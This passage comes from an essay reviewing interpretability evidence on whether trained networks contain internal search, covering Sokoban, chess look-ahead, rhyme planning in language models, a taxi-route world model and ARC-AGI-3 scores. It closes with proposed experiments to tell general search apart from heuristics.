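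This network takes a goal, compares possible plans and chooses one, so it meets the definition of internal search. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described exist. This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a network that searches, which is one of the less certain premises of the compression argument.

But the searcher is narrow. Its weights encode what happens when something moves one square on a grid, which doesn't help with searching a train timetable. Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level by making its route-extending weights 1.4 times as large. The network generalised impressively, but only to a larger board with the same rules. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a generic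 agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in chess

Erik Jenner and colleagues had earlier reported a weaker result in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied a 15-layer transformer with about 109 million parameters that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025). In difficult positions, activations on the squares of later moves in the best line strongly affected the network's choice of the current move. But they followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several, so this look-ahead may not be search.

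Leela's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and probes could often read the later winning moves from the activations. However, 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network's late layers increasingly favour safe play. When the researchers changed the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Leela therefore combines look-ahead with general preferences that work in most positions but sometimes override the look-ahead.

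A theoretical result suggests that networks have more room for search than Vendrov feared. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that performs depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up. With *k* layers, it can look ahead

1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup>

steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 513 for twelve. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can find this solution, given carefully chosen examples that write out the intermediate steps. As in Sokoban and chess, the same rules apply to every instance.

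### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it isn't obvious that it plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a result that Anthropic researchers published in 2025 about the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". A feature (a recognisable pattern in the activations) for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme and shaped the words leading up to it.

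Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because the next word would be "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Its features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. Smaller models also had such features, and making them five times as strong corrected many of these models' mistakes.

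The same models did little planning in rhyming couplets. They mostly wrote the second line without planning a particular last word, and attended to the first line's rhyme near the end. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line, with about 40 per cent success in the larger models. But the words the altered model wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

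Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have piecemeal planning abilities and no unified mechanism. The models do reuse parts, since the "accountant" feature seems to represent the word in any context, whether or not the model is planning to write it. In a Spanish version of the task, the features responded to the planned word in English. Models can therefore use the same features for many tasks without using the same search procedure. The conclusion about planning comes from a few simple tasks, and Hanna and Ameisen didn't directly measure how much the mechanisms for different tasks overlap.

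Even the basic finding varies between models and methods. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. Replacing those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme made Gemma-3-27B produce the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports planning for a rhyme, including changes to the words leading up to it, across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

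This evidence concerns planning for a single word or rhyme, which doesn't require comparing plans. The models studied are also far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model's earlier choices then affect how well it does later. In ordinary pre-training, the text supplies the correct next word at every step.

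### Heuristics, and a map without a search

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found strong evidence for patchworks in arithmetic. According to Sandmann and colleagues' summary of the work, networks can do sums with a collection of heuristics and no general algorithm. In an invented example, one rule could narrow the answer to 47 + 38 to the eighties and another could give a last digit of 5. Together the rules produce 85, although neither computes the sum alone.

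Keyon Vafa and colleagues found what looked like another example of poor internal structure in transformers trained on sequences of turns through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). One transformer, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, many of the streets had physically impossible orientations. Its routes also became much worse when they forced detours. They concluded that the model had not recovered the true map.

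In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same model. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections from its activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they changed the model's internal representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to its destination, the model usually chose the right turn for the new position. The model's errors arose because thousands of intersections share a small set of activations. On unusually long routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at a different one. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of forced-detour rides that reached their destination rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

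In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't rely on generated routes. They adapt a model to small new tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, such as the taxi's location. How the model generalises shows which situations it treats as alike. According to Beckmann and colleagues, this work found that models tend to group states with the same legal next moves. The taxi model does this but also distinguishes individual intersections. The grouping helps when the model mistakes one intersection for another, because a move that is legal at one is then often legal at the other.

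The taxi model therefore has a world model, but the mechanism Beckmann and colleagues describe favours legal turns that point roughly towards the destination, without comparing routes. They call the part that favours this direction a goal compass. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. The compass is a heuristic that works for every destination because all of them are in the same city. The taxi model is thus an example of a policy with a world model and one shared procedure, but in which no one has found search.

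### Which tasks researchers chose

The table summarises what researchers have found in each kind of task.

| Task | What changes between instances | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Walls, boxes and targets | A search that extends and erases routes |
| Chess | The position | Look-ahead along a line of play, which other preferences can override |
| Taxi routes | Start and destination | A map and a compass |
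| Arithmetic | The numbers | Many heuristics |
| General text | Subject, form and purpose | Separate planning mechanisms for different tasks |

The only clear case of search is in Sokoban, where the same rules govern every level. We would expect this from the no-free-lunch objection, because an efficient searcher needs regularities that hold across all its tasks. But taxi routes and arithmetic also have fixed rules, so these evidently don't guarantee search. The likely difference is that simple heuristics do well enough in those tasks, whereas a Sokoban player who ignores the consequences of a push soon gets stuck.

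This pattern is weak evidence, because researchers looked for search where they expected to find it. Sokoban is a standard planning benchmark, and Bush and colleagues chose a type of network that already behaved as if it planned. The network's layout matches the board square for square, and it does extra computation for each move. Jenner and colleagues selected complex chess positions and warned that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Leela's network also learned by imitating the results of a separate tree search.

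Suppose half of all game-playing networks and half of all general-purpose networks contain a search. Researchers who examined 18 game-playing networks and two general-purpose ones would expect to find nine searches in the first group and one in the second, because of this selection alone. The real imbalance could be greater, because a search is easier to recognise when its plans appear as arrows on a board. Failing to find a general search in language models is therefore only weak evidence that they lack one.

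### Performance in unfamiliar games

The strongest recent evidence of generality comes from behaviour. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract puzzle games with no instructions, so a player must explore each game to work out its rules and goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's newest flagship model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a game. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

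| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand, which it used to keep track of the game and plan its actions.

Stored answers can't plausibly explain these results, because the model had to discover the rules and goal of each game as it played. The results also count against the view that the policy is a patchwork of complete routines, one for each game. Anyone who still believes heuristics are enough has to explain how a policy can combine them to handle new games.

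Recombination might do that. The games in ARC-AGI-3 rely only on what its designers call core knowledge, such as basic ideas about objects, so they have much more in common than arbitrary environments do. Suppose a policy has 25 routines, such as finding out which object the player controls or testing what a switch does. It could use three different routines in 13,800 different orders, enough for many more games than anyone has built. But something has to choose the right sequence, as with the office assistant's routines. We can't tell from the score whether it does so by comparing sequences, which would be a general search, or by following learned cues about which routine to use next.

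The games are also easier for a planner than most real tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' caution that the games are closed and deterministic, and that a near-perfect score doesn't prove a system is AGI. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can learn a rule from a few trials and rely on it.

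The gap between the harnesses shows that the network is only part of the policy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using settings that kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Studies of individual activations could therefore miss a search that the model carries out across its written steps and notes.

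### Tests that could tell them apart

One test is to disable a component that matters for planning in one task and measure the loss in unrelated tasks. Taufeeque and colleagues did the first half of this test in Sokoban. When they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference wasn't due to the number of channels.

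The same experiment on a general-purpose model would need control tasks that require no planning. The table gives invented losses, in percentage points, from disabling a component that the model needs for Sokoban.

| Task | If it is a general search | If it is a Sokoban routine | If it is general working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Planning a trip | 45 | 2 | 45 |
| Scheduling repairs | 40 | 1 | 40 |
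| Summarising a long report | 2 | 1 | 40 |

Without the last row, working memory would look just like a general search. Researchers would also have to disable groups of components, because a network may have backup components. Ma and Rui found that replacing the output of any one attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) had no measurable effect on Gemma's rhymes, but replacing five heads together produced about three-quarters of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break.

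Researchers could also give the policy a new goal by changing its activations and see whether it finds a suitable plan. A change of direction wouldn't be enough to show search, because Beckmann and colleagues could make the taxi model drive in a chosen direction for 12 moves by turning its compass, even though it wasn't comparing routes. The new goal should be one that the obvious heuristic can't reach, such as a destination across a river whose only bridge lies in the opposite direction. A policy that searches an accurate map would head for the bridge, while one that follows a compass would drive to the riverbank. To test whether the policy uses the same search for different tasks, researchers could find where it represents its goal in one task and check whether changing the same activations redirects its plans in an unrelated one.

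The most direct test of the no-free-lunch objection would vary how closely the training tasks are related. The experiments on task diversity described earlier did this with prediction tasks that one formula could solve, but this question calls for tasks that require planning. Researchers could train networks of equal size on three sets of games, with the same number of games in each set. Games in the first set would share all their rules, those in the second would share a grid but differ in how pieces move, and those in the third would have no common layout or rules. Training data can change what a network contains. Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi models of the same size, one trained on random walks and the other on slightly varied shortest routes. They could reliably identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections in the first model but only 17.1 per cent in the second, although both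 had trained on the same city.

After training, the researchers would disable the planning components they found using one game and test the network on the others. If the objection is right, this should impair play on fewer of the other games as the games become less alike, until each kind of game has its own search or heuristics. If it still impaired play on games with nothing obvious in common, but didn't affect equally difficult tasks that need no planning, that would be strong evidence for one general search.
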